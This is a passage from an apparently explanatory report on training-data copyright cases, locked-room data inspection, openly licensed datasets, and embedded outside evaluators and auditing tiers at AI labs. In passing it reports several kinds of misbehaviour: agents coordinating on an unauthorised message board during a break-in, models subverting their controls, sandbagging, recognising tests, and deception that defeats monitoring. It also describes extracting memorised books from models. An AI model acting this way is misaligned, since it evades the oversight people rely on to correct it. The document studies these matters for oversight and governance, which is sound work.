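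Under Judge Alsup's reasoning, a company can name the books it used with little legal risk if it bought them, but could lose a great deal of money if it pirated them. Other judges don't have to follow his ruling, so even a company that bought its books can't be sure that naming them is safe.

### The cases against OpenAI

In the biggest American dispute, The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, and other newspapers and many authors have brought similar cases. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that the publishers' claims cover 10.8 million works. On 2 November 2026 the parties were waiting for a federal judge in New York to decide whether he could settle the fair use question without a trial.

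The US government supports OpenAI on fair use. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, supports neither side. It argues that training ChatGPT's models was likely fair use, but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers likely isn't.

As in the Anthropic case, the plaintiffs have looked for evidence in OpenAI's records. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Produce Slack Messages About IP Risks, Data Deletion* (2025) reported that Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company to hand over internal messages about deleting its copies of books from Library Genesis, a pirate library. She rejected OpenAI's argument that most of the documents were confidential legal advice. In March 2026 she also ordered it to produce parts of its president's journal.

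If OpenAI wins on fair use, developers will have less reason to hide their sources. They still won't have permission to publish the texts, and the ruling may not protect those who used pirated copies. If OpenAI loses, every source a developer names could lead to a claim for damages, so companies would have a strong reason to keep the public summaries required in California and the EU as vague as the law allows.

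### Inspecting training data in a locked room

These lawsuits have also produced a practical procedure for showing secret data to the opposing side. The law firm Sterne Kessler traces it to OpenAI's 2024 agreement with a group of authors that included the comedian Sarah Silverman. Futurism reported that this was the first time OpenAI had let outsiders see its training data. Lawyers adapted the procedure from one they already used for source code, and other companies then adopted it.

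Anthropic and the authors suing it agreed on their version in February 2025. The *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order Regarding Training Data and Source Code* (2025) sets out what happens:

1. **Approval.** Each reviewer must qualify under the court's confidentiality order and sign a nondisclosure agreement. The authors' side gives Anthropic the reviewer's name at least three days before the first visit.
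2. **Arrival.** The reviewer comes to Anthropic's office in San Francisco, or another secure place the company chooses, shows government identification and signs a log.
3. **Search.** The data is on a computer with no internet connection, along with a directory of the files and standard tools for searching text. The reviewers can ask Anthropic to install other software.
4. **Notes.** Reviewers can't bring phones, cameras or storage devices. They may take notes on a separate computer and record which files they found, but may not copy the data into their notes. Anthropic may watch from outside the room, and only to prevent copying.
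5. **Copies.** To take a passage away, a reviewer saves it in a special folder with its exact location. Anthropic has five business days to provide a copy or object. If the two sides can't agree, the judge decides.

A search can succeed under such conditions. Sterne Kessler cites *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*, in which access to the training data let the court see the copied work and led it to rule for Thomson Reuters on those copies without a trial.

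The size of the datasets is the main practical difficulty. In the OpenAI case, the authors' team cancelled a search for one book in one dataset because it would have taken more than six hours. The firm suggests that a developer could instead produce an index or a list of hashes covering every work in the dataset, for the authors to compare with their own books. An index is quicker to search, but the authors have to trust that the developer made it correctly and left nothing out. Hashes of whole files would also miss a book if the developer had cleaned or reformatted the text.

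A safety auditor could use the same room and software to look for leaked test questions or for documents about biological weapons, and would be much less threatening to the company than lawyers seeking money from it.

The public learns little from this arrangement. The reviewers are looking for their clients' works and can't publish other things they notice. Access also requires a lawsuit. An auditor would need a contract or a law that granted access and allowed them to publish their conclusions.

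### Personal data and chat logs

A dataset copied from the web contains names, addresses, gossip and medical stories. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information about an identifiable person, even if it was already public. A developer that shares such data needs a legal basis, such as the person's consent or a legitimate interest that the person's rights don't outweigh, and should share no more than the purpose requires. Stricter rules apply to information about health, religion and political opinions, and to sending data outside the EU.

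Privacy rules are a serious obstacle to publishing a web dataset, because a developer can't ask millions of people for consent or recall the copies if someone later demands erasure. They are less of an obstacle to inspection, because a developer can let one auditor search the data in a locked room for a specific purpose, such as finding leaked test questions, and can limit what the auditor sees.

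Removing personal details from training data protects privacy only partly. Kandpal and colleagues used a program to remove email addresses, phone numbers and internet addresses from their training text, but it would have missed a sentence that named a person, their employer and their illness. The GDPR doesn't apply to truly anonymous data, but it still applies if a developer replaces names with codes and someone could work out who the people are.

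Chat logs are more sensitive than most web text, because people tell chatbots things they would never post publicly. The logs are also some of the best evidence of what a model does in real use. The newspapers suing OpenAI wanted its logs for their case, and in May 2025 Judge Wang, in *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig.*, ordered the company to keep all the ChatGPT output it would otherwise delete, even when users had asked for the deletion or privacy laws required it.

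OpenAI told its users that it was challenging an order that didn't fit its privacy standards, but had to comply with it. OpenAI no longer had to keep new logs after 26 September, following an agreement between the two sides, according to Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* (2025).

Wang also ordered OpenAI to give the plaintiffs 20 million conversations from December 2022 to November 2024. The law firm Anderson Kill says this was a small sample of the billions the company keeps. The sample left out deleted chats, temporary chats and business accounts. A court order keeps the conversations confidential. OpenAI also removed identifying details, but the firm says it is unclear how well this worked. In its objection, OpenAI (2025) argued that Wang had given too little weight to the privacy of users uninvolved in the lawsuit.

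That objection was reasonable, since most of the 20 million conversations presumably had nothing to do with newspapers. OpenAI could have revealed less by searching the logs for copied articles and handing over only the matches. But the plaintiffs would have had to trust their opponent's search, and could not have measured how often copying occurred in ordinary conversations. In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million logs from before it introduced a filter against reproducing protected text, as Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports.

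### Books extracted from commercial models

Outsiders can sometimes learn what is in the training data without anyone's permission, because models memorise parts of it. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tried to recover books from four then publicly available commercial models, made by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, using only black-box access. They tried eleven books still under copyright and recovered almost the entire text of two of them from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Most of their experiments recovered 10% of the text or less. They told the companies about the results and waited 90 days before publishing.

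When a model reproduces nearly a whole book, the book was almost certainly in its training data. An inspector who can't get a model to reproduce a book learns very little about whether the developer used it, because the model may have trained on the book without memorising it, or the company's safeguards may have blocked the answer. Cryptographic methods might one day let a developer prove what it trained on.

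Extraction also doesn't reveal where the developer got the book, because a model would presumably memorise a bought copy and a pirated copy equally well. The source was the decisive question in the Anthropic case, so the authors would have needed the company's records even if Claude had reproduced their novels.

Memorised text may also create legal problems for open models. Ahmed and colleagues cite a German ruling against OpenAI, which found that text memorised in a model can itself be an infringing copy. The ruling was under appeal when they wrote. If higher courts agree, a developer that publishes its weights might be distributing copies of any books the model has memorised, and could face some of the same copyright risk as if it had published the dataset.

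### Openly licensed datasets

A developer could avoid most of the copyright problem by using only text that anyone may share. To test how well this works, Kandpal and colleagues built the Common Pile, a collection of about eight terabytes of text from 30 sources, including research papers, government documents, old books, computer code and transcripts of YouTube videos. The text is either in the public domain or under a licence that lets people use, change and share it for any purpose.

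| Dataset | Size | How it differs from the Common Pile |
|---|---|---|
| Common Pile | 7.6 terabytes | – |
| Common Corpus | 7.4 terabytes | Covers more languages, with much less English, and lacks full licence records for some documents |
| KL3M | 3 terabytes | Consists almost entirely of government documents |
| Open License Corpus | 0.85 terabytes | Has 12 sources, including one without an open licence |

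They then trained two models with 7 billion parameters, called Comma, one on 1 trillion tokens and the other on 2 trillion. The first beat earlier models of the same size and training budget on more than half of the tests, and was especially good at programming and academic knowledge. It did worse on some tests of everyday common sense, possibly because the dataset contains few personal blogs or pages about hobbies and sports. The second was competitive with Meta's Llama 2 of the same size.

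These results show that a developer can build a decent small model without unlicensed text, but not that it could build a leading one. Qwen 3's 8-billion-parameter version, trained on 36 trillion tokens, did better than Comma on most tests. Kandpal and colleagues had to repeat some sources up to 16 times to reach even 2 trillion tokens.

The researchers also couldn't be certain that everything in the dataset was free to share. People sometimes upload a copyrighted work under a false open licence, which the researchers call licence laundering. They excluded sources they didn't trust and checked the 1,000 largest web domains by hand, but expect that some mistakes remain.

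Even a genuine licence can be hard to interpret. Some licences require anyone who adapts a work to share the result on the same terms. The Common Pile includes such text, but the Dutch dataset presented in *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (2026) excludes it because its compilers think a model might count as an adaptation of its training text. The developer would then have to release the model on those terms too.

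An open licence doesn't protect the privacy of the people a text describes. The Common Pile contains millions of pages of American court decisions. These name the people involved and often describe painful events in their lives, and the judges who wrote them can't consent on those people's behalf.

Openly licensed training data greatly helps inspectors, because they can download the whole dataset, search it and publish what they find. Developers who limit themselves to such data give up the most in languages with less open text. *The German Commons* contains 154 billion tokens of openly licensed German, less than 3% of what Ai2 used to pretrain Olmo 3.

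## Evaluators working inside AI companies

Most developers are unwilling to train only on data that anyone may share, and they also keep their logs, test results and internal documents private. The main alternative to publishing this material is to let a few outsiders work inside the company, see much of it, and report their conclusions publicly. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives the usual reason, which is that the company wants to account publicly for its decisions, but some of the information behind them would help criminals or competitors. It therefore shows that information to evaluators and has them publish evidence and conclusions.

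Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests miss a lot and that evaluators therefore need to work inside the company. A model can do serious harm while only the company's staff are using it. Safety also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every place where a model runs. In addition, a finished model may recognise that it is being tested. Apollo Research adds that the behaviour behind the Hugging Face break-in arose much earlier in development, so no test of a final version could have caught it.

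The public can rely on an embedded evaluator's conclusions only if four things are true:

- The evaluator sees enough to find a serious problem if there is one.
- The evaluator is independent enough of the company to look for it.
- The evaluator may report what they find honestly.
- Readers can tell what the published report leaves out, and how much it matters.

An evaluator with full access who is not allowed to publish can still help the company fix its mistakes, but the public learns no more than if the company had never let the evaluator in.

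### Frontier AI auditing

Brundage and colleagues drew up the most detailed plan for this kind of inspection, which they call frontier AI auditing, in January 2026. Outsiders with deep, secure access to private information would verify a leading developer's claims about safety and security and compare its systems and practices with relevant standards.

They want auditors to examine the whole company, because an audit can be right about one model and still mislead people about the company. They describe four ways this can happen. An auditor may find the public chatbot well guarded while staff use a riskier model with wider permissions. The company may loosen a filter or add a tool after the audit. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still do harm as part of an agent carrying out a long series of steps. Or the company may protect its public service well but secure the model's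 weights poorly, so a thief could run the model without any of the safeguards the auditor tested.

Their plan has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves.

| Level | Time and access | Can catch | Can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months, with API access to several versions of a model, its reasoning text and some private documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, and glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that take skill to bring out, and any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
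| AAL-2, moderate | Months, with grey-box access, samples of logs, records of computing use and staff interviews | Negligence, cherry-picked test results, and gaps between policy and practice | Problems outside the samples, hidden training runs and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Years, with white-box access to all models and authority to examine any decision | Most concealment, including major undisclosed training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself, or collusion between several parties | Several million dollars a year |
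| AAL-4, very high | Continuous, with tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones. In January they considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible. They thought that with heavy investment from companies and funders, AAL-3 might become possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027. They stress that their cost estimates are very uncertain.

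At AAL-1 and AAL-2, the auditor assumes that the company isn't actively trying to deceive them. Such audits can find honest mistakes and careless work, but they are unlikely to expose fraud. They are therefore much less useful to a reader who distrusts the company than to one who worries mainly about carelessness.

The rules on independence also become stricter with each level. An AAL-1 auditor must disclose conflicts of interest. AAL-2 auditors must also observe a cooling-off period when moving between auditing and industry, and must not rely on one client for their income. At AAL-3, someone other than the audited company must pay for the audit. Brundage and colleagues also propose a nonprofit to audit the auditors, modelled on the body that oversees the accountants of American public companies. When a company refuses access without a good reason, they want auditors to count the refusal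 against it.

Several of the paper's contributors work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which stand to gain if companies adopt the plan. But the plan would also restrict whom those groups can hire and who can pay them.

### The pledges of September 2026

Embedding evaluators in AI companies moved quickly from proposal to practice after the Hugging Face break-in. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei called on every frontier company to give embedded evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and committed Anthropic to doing so at once. The evaluators would verify that the company follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess training processes as well as finished models (passage quoted in full in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place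 inside banks.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made a similar promise on 12 September. OpenAI and Anthropic also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Anthropic, signatories pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. This pledge is weaker than what Amodei and Altman had promised, because a company could partner with an auditor without giving it anything like an employee's access.

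The AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition of evaluation groups that includes METR, replied on 18 September with a letter setting out its conditions. Dozens of people signed, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) summarises the demands:

- the same access to systems, data, tools and workspaces as the company's own assessors
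- unhindered access to the board and other governing bodies
- freedom to publish results
- protection from coercion and retaliation
- several evaluators at each company, with different perspectives and specialities

### What the companies agreed to

Anthropic announced its first partner, the consulting company Accenture, on the day of the letter. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead work on testing models and safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such evaluations. Anthropic acknowledged that no standards yet existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and that nobody had settled how to fund them.

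On 15 October, Anthropic said it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the company gave the six evaluators equipment and a workspace but can still require some redactions. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), an article on a Japanese news site, reports that their access to internal tools and systems nearly matches that of Anthropic's own risk-assessment team. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and has had early talks with Hugging Face.

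OpenAI followed on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors, each with a different job:

- **Apollo Research** is studying whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists four questions: whether training rewards subversion, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens when OpenAI's staff use the models, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it.
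- **METR** is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors missed. It can set its own priorities within that run. The two also have a preliminary agreement for METR to test OpenAI's monitoring.
- **Transluce**, a nonprofit research lab, is reviewing how well OpenAI's own tests measure deception, manipulation and similar behaviour.
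- **Goodfire**, a company that studies the inner workings of models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training. It plans to publish some findings, but mainly works for OpenAI's researchers.

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from its earlier contracts with outside testers. Testers needed OpenAI's written approval before publishing anything, and the contracts treated unreleased models and their outputs as confidential. The contract terms were confidential too, so testers couldn't freely tell readers what restrictions they had accepted.

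In the table, a dash marks missing information and doesn't mean that the agreement lacks such a term.

| Term | OpenAI's contracts, 2025 | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Before a model's release | Ongoing, under Amodei's pledge | Four months | Six weeks from early December 2026 |
| Access | Usually models ready for release, with deeper access when a test needs it | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk team | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records, and approved staff | A handful of models, selected internal tests, many transcripts, and safety documents |
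| Pay | OpenAI offers it to all testers, and some decline | – | – | None, but OpenAI covers computing, equipment and workspace |
| Staff approval | – | – | – | OpenAI approves each person |
| Redaction | OpenAI reviews the whole text | Anthropic may cut any non-public information | OpenAI may request cuts of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI may request cuts of intellectual property and other non-public information |
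| Publication | Only with written approval | No veto over conclusions | Two reports, with limits on what staff say in conversation | Transluce controls the text, but can't publish results on internal-only models |
| Appeal | – | – | – | OpenAI's executives, then a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board |

The largest change since 2025 is that evaluators may now tell readers what restrictions they work under. METR, Apollo Research and Transluce can say when redactions affected their conclusions or the evidence for them. Apollo Research calls this "meta-transparency" and considers it essential to its agreement. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, also reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions. Anthropic could have vetoed METR's October review, which the two had arranged before the new terms.

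### Six weeks at OpenAI

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains the pilot's terms in unusual detail. Transluce staff will see a few models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and read the models' raw reasoning. They can also run some of their own tests on these models. They can ask for more, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused, and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

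The evaluator can take disputes first to its contact at OpenAI, and then to senior executives and the Safety and Security Committee, a group on the OpenAI Foundation's board that oversees the company independently. It can also go straight to the committee, which will receive the complete, unredacted report.

Suppose Transluce finds that one of OpenAI's tests for deception misses half the lies of a released model and nearly all the lies of an internal one. Transluce could publish the result for the released model, except for any confidential details OpenAI had removed, but it couldn't publish the result for the internal model. It could tell readers that a restriction had meaningfully affected its conclusions. The committee would see both results. The public would learn that the test was poor and that something was missing from the report, but not that the test was worse on the internal model.

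OpenAI presumably wants this restriction because results on an unreleased model could reveal to competitors what it is about to launch. But the restriction weakens one of the best arguments for embedding evaluators, that some of the worst risks arise while a model is still internal. If the final report omits internal models, that isn't evidence that the evaluators found no problems with them. A better rule would let Transluce publish the results once OpenAI released the model, or after a fixed period if OpenAI never did.

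The report will use AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, to document the conditions Transluce worked under. If other evaluators do the same, readers will be able to compare their access without reading every contract. Transluce says that its access isn't comparable to an employee's, and that assessments like this can't replace other kinds of public transparency and oversight. It plans a fuller assessment with OpenAI in early 2027, but the details are not final.

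### What the evaluators can see

Critics of the OpenAI pilots mostly object to how little the evaluators can see. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, who says that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees. None can read the company's internal Slack messages. Von Arx finds it absurd to call someone an employee if they have no Slack access and may discuss the company only with approved colleagues.

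OpenAI replied that no standards exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to other employees and can request official statements about things they learn informally.

The evaluators' lack of access to Slack is a serious limitation. A safety document contains what a company decided to write down, often after several people edited it. Staff are more likely to mention in messages that a test was rushed or that they don't believe its result. OpenAI can fairly decline to open every message to outsiders, because many would be unrelated to safety and some would be personal. It could instead let evaluators search the channels its safety and training teams use.

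Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors and the questions they are investigating, and points out that nobody forced OpenAI to invite them. But Mowshowitz also says the programme doesn't meet Altman's commitment, and notes that OpenAI justified the programme by the Accord without mentioning that commitment. The criticism is correct, because Altman promised employee-like access and one of OpenAI's own assessors says it doesn't have that access.

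The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in shows what evaluators can do with limited access. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) identifies the three researchers as two METR employees and a contractor for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They had six days and seven agreed questions, and could not query the main model involved. Together they spent 18 working days on the investigation, or about 144 hours at eight hours a day. The blue team in Taylor and colleagues' sandbagging game had slightly more time to examine five models prepared for the game, and classified only one correctly.

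Even so, the public learned a great deal from the outside investigation, much more than from OpenAI's own technical report. The investigators found that OpenAI's agents had coordinated over several days on a shared message board that nobody had authorised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, had found OpenAI's report disappointing because it mostly confirmed what people already knew and left the most important questions unanswered.

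The comparison is good evidence that outsiders can add something even on a short visit. But the researchers were investigating a known incident and knew roughly where to look. Seven questions agreed in advance would be a poor way to find a problem that nobody at the company suspected.

The amount of material is another obstacle. After Anthropic found transcripts it had missed while preparing files for METR, it widened its search for incidents to about 481 million transcripts. Anthropic reports that an automatic scan flagged 9.2 million of them, which Claude then reviewed. The search found no further cases as serious as the four Anthropic already knew about. Six people can't read 9.2 million transcripts, so evaluators have to trust the company's search, check a sample, or run their own search. If they run their own search here, it would make sense to use another company's model, since Claude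 might overlook the same things when reviewing a transcript that it overlooked when writing it.

The Transluce pilot is similar in length to an AAL-1 audit, but it includes transcripts and safety documents that Brundage and colleagues associate with AAL-2. Apollo Research's four months of work and METR's work at Anthropic are closer to AAL-2. None of the OpenAI pilots gives evaluators the AAL-3 authority to examine any system or decision they choose.

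### Whether the evaluators are independent

Gyges argues that METR can't be a meaningful check on Anthropic. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks the rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR from auditing Anthropic. Gyges also argues that METR's team is too small and that Anthropic can take away any power METR has over it.

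A bank supervisor has a regulator's powers and can enter a bank without the bank's consent. METR is inside Anthropic only because Anthropic invited it, and Congress has not passed a law giving evaluators a right to be there.

METR's record is better than Gyges' argument about personal ties would suggest. In October it called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" in a published review, and in November it wrote that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold. An evaluator mainly trying to please its friends would probably have written something milder. The ties could still affect which questions METR thinks to ask, and readers can't tell that from a published report.

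Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture looks like a harder case than METR because it earns money by helping businesses and governments adopt AI, so it gains when customers trust the models. If spent evenly over the five years, Accenture's $1 billion comes to $200 million a year, enough for about 200 AAL-2 audits at Brundage and colleagues' lowest estimate. That money could pay to train many of the evaluators the field lacks. Accenture would also have a large investment in an evaluation business that depends on companies like Anthropic continuing to invite it in.

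Mowshowitz compares Goodfire's work to that of an ordinary contractor, and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire's help may well make OpenAI's models safer, but its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, so the public shouldn't count it as a fourth independent inspector.

Transluce has the clearest financial separation, because neither the organisation nor its staff accept payment from OpenAI for the pilot. However, OpenAI must approve each person Transluce sends, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These are reasonable concerns, but it would be easier to check that OpenAI doesn't use this power to exclude its critics if Transluce also published how many people OpenAI rejected and the reason for each rejection.

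### Whether employees can talk to them

Von Arx says interviews with employees help evaluators find their blind spots. But at OpenAI, if an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo Research's team, the team must inform the company before having a substantive conversation. So an unlisted employee who thinks a manager is hiding a problem can't discuss it with the team without the company finding out.

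Evaluators also have difficulty publishing what employees say in approved conversations. Mowshowitz quotes Apollo Research's explanation of the rule. If an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was switched off for a weekend, Apollo Research can publish this only after OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research establishes it independently, for example from logs. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo Research can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule protects the company from gossip and misunderstandings, and a careful evaluator would want a second source anyway. But it works badly when no record exists, which is when an employee's memory matters most.

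These rules became more important when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers around the start of October. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, reports that the company accused Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. It said they had broken its policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information". According to Bloomberg, some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure.

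When Nolan wrote on 5 October, OpenAI had not named the organisation, and the three had not commented publicly on the dismissals. Korbak said he had been OpenAI's technical contact for METR's Hugging Face investigation, but nobody had shown that the information he was accused of sharing was related to it. Greg Casar, a member of Congress, said it looked as if OpenAI was firing whistleblowers and promised to demand transparency from the company.

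Outsiders can't tell whether the dismissals were fair without knowing what the researchers shared, and with whom. If they passed on details of OpenAI's infrastructure that the other organisation didn't need, the company had a legitimate complaint, because those details could help someone break into its systems. If they gave an evaluator information that it needed but OpenAI preferred to withhold, the dismissals punished them for helping the kind of outside inspection that the company says it values.

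The law probably doesn't protect them either way. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, said that California protects whistleblowers who go to the government, law enforcement or someone within their own company, but not those who go to private organisations or the press. Bullock thinks it probably shouldn't protect the second group. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, argues that the dismissals show the danger of self-policing. Koch helps AI whistleblowers speak out, so one would expect this view. But whoever was right, an employee who is unsure which conversations with an evaluator the company allows now has a strong reason to say less.

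Companies could reduce this problem by putting the rule in writing. For example, OpenAI could promise not to punish anyone for answering an embedded evaluator's questions truthfully, even if the answer includes confidential information, as long as the evaluator is bound to protect it. The evaluators' letter asked for evaluators to be protected from retaliation. Employees need that protection more because they, unlike evaluators, could lose their jobs for upsetting OpenAI.

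### Whether readers can judge what is missing

Readers can learn about unpublished evidence from METR's two rounds of work at Anthropic. For the October review, Jurkovic and colleagues read the internal version of Anthropic's August risk report, which contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version. Those examples made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

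A reader who had only the public report would therefore have been too optimistic about the monitoring. METR couldn't show readers the examples, but it could tell them whether the examples justified more or less confidence in the monitoring, which is often what a reader most needs to know. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk from misaligned models was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. It wasn't confident that its own methods would have detected a higher risk. This conclusion is more useful than "low risk" alone because it implies that the judgement could change with a more capable model.

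METR had deeper access for the November assessment, and the redactions were heavier. It included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, and described every redaction that mattered to its conclusions. Sometimes describing what was missing would have revealed the confidential information. METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it.

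That uncertainty makes the redactions a bigger problem. If the hidden evidence were a single measured number, most experts would interpret it the same way, and the public would lose little by relying on METR's summary. When experts could reasonably disagree about what the evidence means, readers need to see it themselves or hear from someone else who has. They have only the interpretations of one small team and the company it was assessing.

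A second team with the same access would help readers judge the first team's conclusions. Brundage and colleagues require several separately chosen teams only at AAL-4, which also demands hardware checks and continuous monitoring, but a company could ask two evaluators to read the same redacted evidence long before it had either. Readers would have more reason to believe a conclusion that both teams reached without consulting each other, and they would know from a disagreement that the evidence was unclear.

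Tests that other people can repeat would help too. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of Hugging Face, made this point after Anthropic's October announcement, according to EconoTimes. An embedded evaluator could publish the method and code of a test it ran on a secret model, so that others could run it on the released version and compare the results.

Goyal and colleagues describe a choice between a few embedded evaluators with a lot of access and many outside auditors with more independence but less access, but companies and governments can use both. Outside auditors can check whether a released model behaves as an embedded evaluator said it would, but only someone inside can check the training run or the internal model. Apollo Research and METR are both investigating misbehaviour during training at OpenAI, so their reports may allow the first comparison of two evaluators' accounts of the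 same company.

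## Inspection without handing over the model

Evaluators who work inside a company have to see its secrets, so the company wants a say in who they are and what they publish. But outsiders can also learn about a model without holding its weights or reading its training data. The simplest way is for the developer to run the model and let inspectors use it over the internet. More elaborate methods use special hardware or cryptography to reduce how much the two sides need to trust each other.

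### Structured access

A weights file is information that people can copy and change, but it is also a tool that people can use without owning it. Shevlane (2022) bases the argument of *Structured Access* on this difference. Under structured access, the developer keeps the model and lets others use it, subject to rules about who may use it and for what. The developer also prevents users from modifying or copying the model, because a modified copy wouldn't have to follow the rules.

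A developer that runs its model as a service keeps controls it would lose by publishing the weights. Shevlane mainly argues that a developer can't get the same control by publishing only some of the information. Microsoft researchers tried this with DialoGPT, a chatbot that sometimes produced offensive text. They published the model but withheld the last piece of code needed to generate text. People either couldn't use the model at all or found substitute code online and could use the model however they liked.

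Inspectors could use such a service to do more than chat with a model. Shevlane suggests that a researcher could write a program to analyse the model's internals, send it to the developer to run, and get back only the results. This is an early version of what Casper and colleagues later called de facto white-box access.

*Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) examined what researchers would need from such access, drawing on a review of 66 AI safety papers and interviews with 12 researchers. None of the 25 papers on interpretability, the study of how models work inside, relied on an API alone. Fourteen used models from the researchers' own organisation, nine used open models, and two used a mixture. APIs were more useful for testing behaviour, and five of the 15 papers on evaluation relied on them.

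Seven interviewees, all academics, said that whether they did a project often depended on access. Eight complained that developers revealed too little about the models available through their APIs. In one case, a researcher attributed a model's odd behaviour to training on human feedback, then learned after publication that the developer hadn't trained it that way.

Bucknall and Trager propose a "research API" for trusted researchers. It would offer fine-tuning, word probabilities, control over how the model picks words, and better information about the model and its data. It would also keep old versions available and include families of models that differ in one respect, such as size. Most of this resembles level AL2 in the scheme that Charnock and colleagues later proposed for the EU.

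Activations aren't among the core features, although several interviewees expected tools for studying them to become important. A developer might be able to offer much of the benefit without revealing the activations themselves. Bucknall and Trager point out that a researcher can train a probe on a model's activations without seeing their values. A developer could run lie detectors like those of Goyal and colleagues this way and return only the verdicts.

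### Who decides who may look

One objection to structured access is that the developer chooses who gets in. It can turn down a critic, or close the account of someone who finds something embarrassing. Shevlane replies that governments could require developers to give outside researchers a minimum level of access, and adds in *Sharing Powerful AI Models* that a neutral third party could decide which uses to allow. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) similarly recommends an independently mediated access programme for researchers.

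Shevlane also argues that publishing weights doesn't really spread power, because it lets people use a technology as they like without giving them any say over how others use it. This is a good reply to people who want the public to govern AI, but a weaker one to inspectors, who mostly want the freedom to examine models. Anyone who downloads GLM-5.2 can test it and publish an unflattering result without permission.

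Researchers also face legal risks. Companies' terms of service often forbid users from trying to get harmful output, which safety testers have to do. *AI System Access for Researchers and Other Third Parties*, from NTIA, the US agency that also reported on open weights, warns that researchers could face claims for breaking a contract, infringing copyright or getting around a system's controls. In comments to the agency, several people asked for a safe harbour, a promise that researchers who act in good faith won't be punished.

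In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI companies make a legal commitment not to sue good-faith safety researchers and a technical commitment not to suspend their accounts. They also suggested letting universities or other trusted bodies vet researchers in advance, because a company can't easily tell a tester from an attacker by their prompts.

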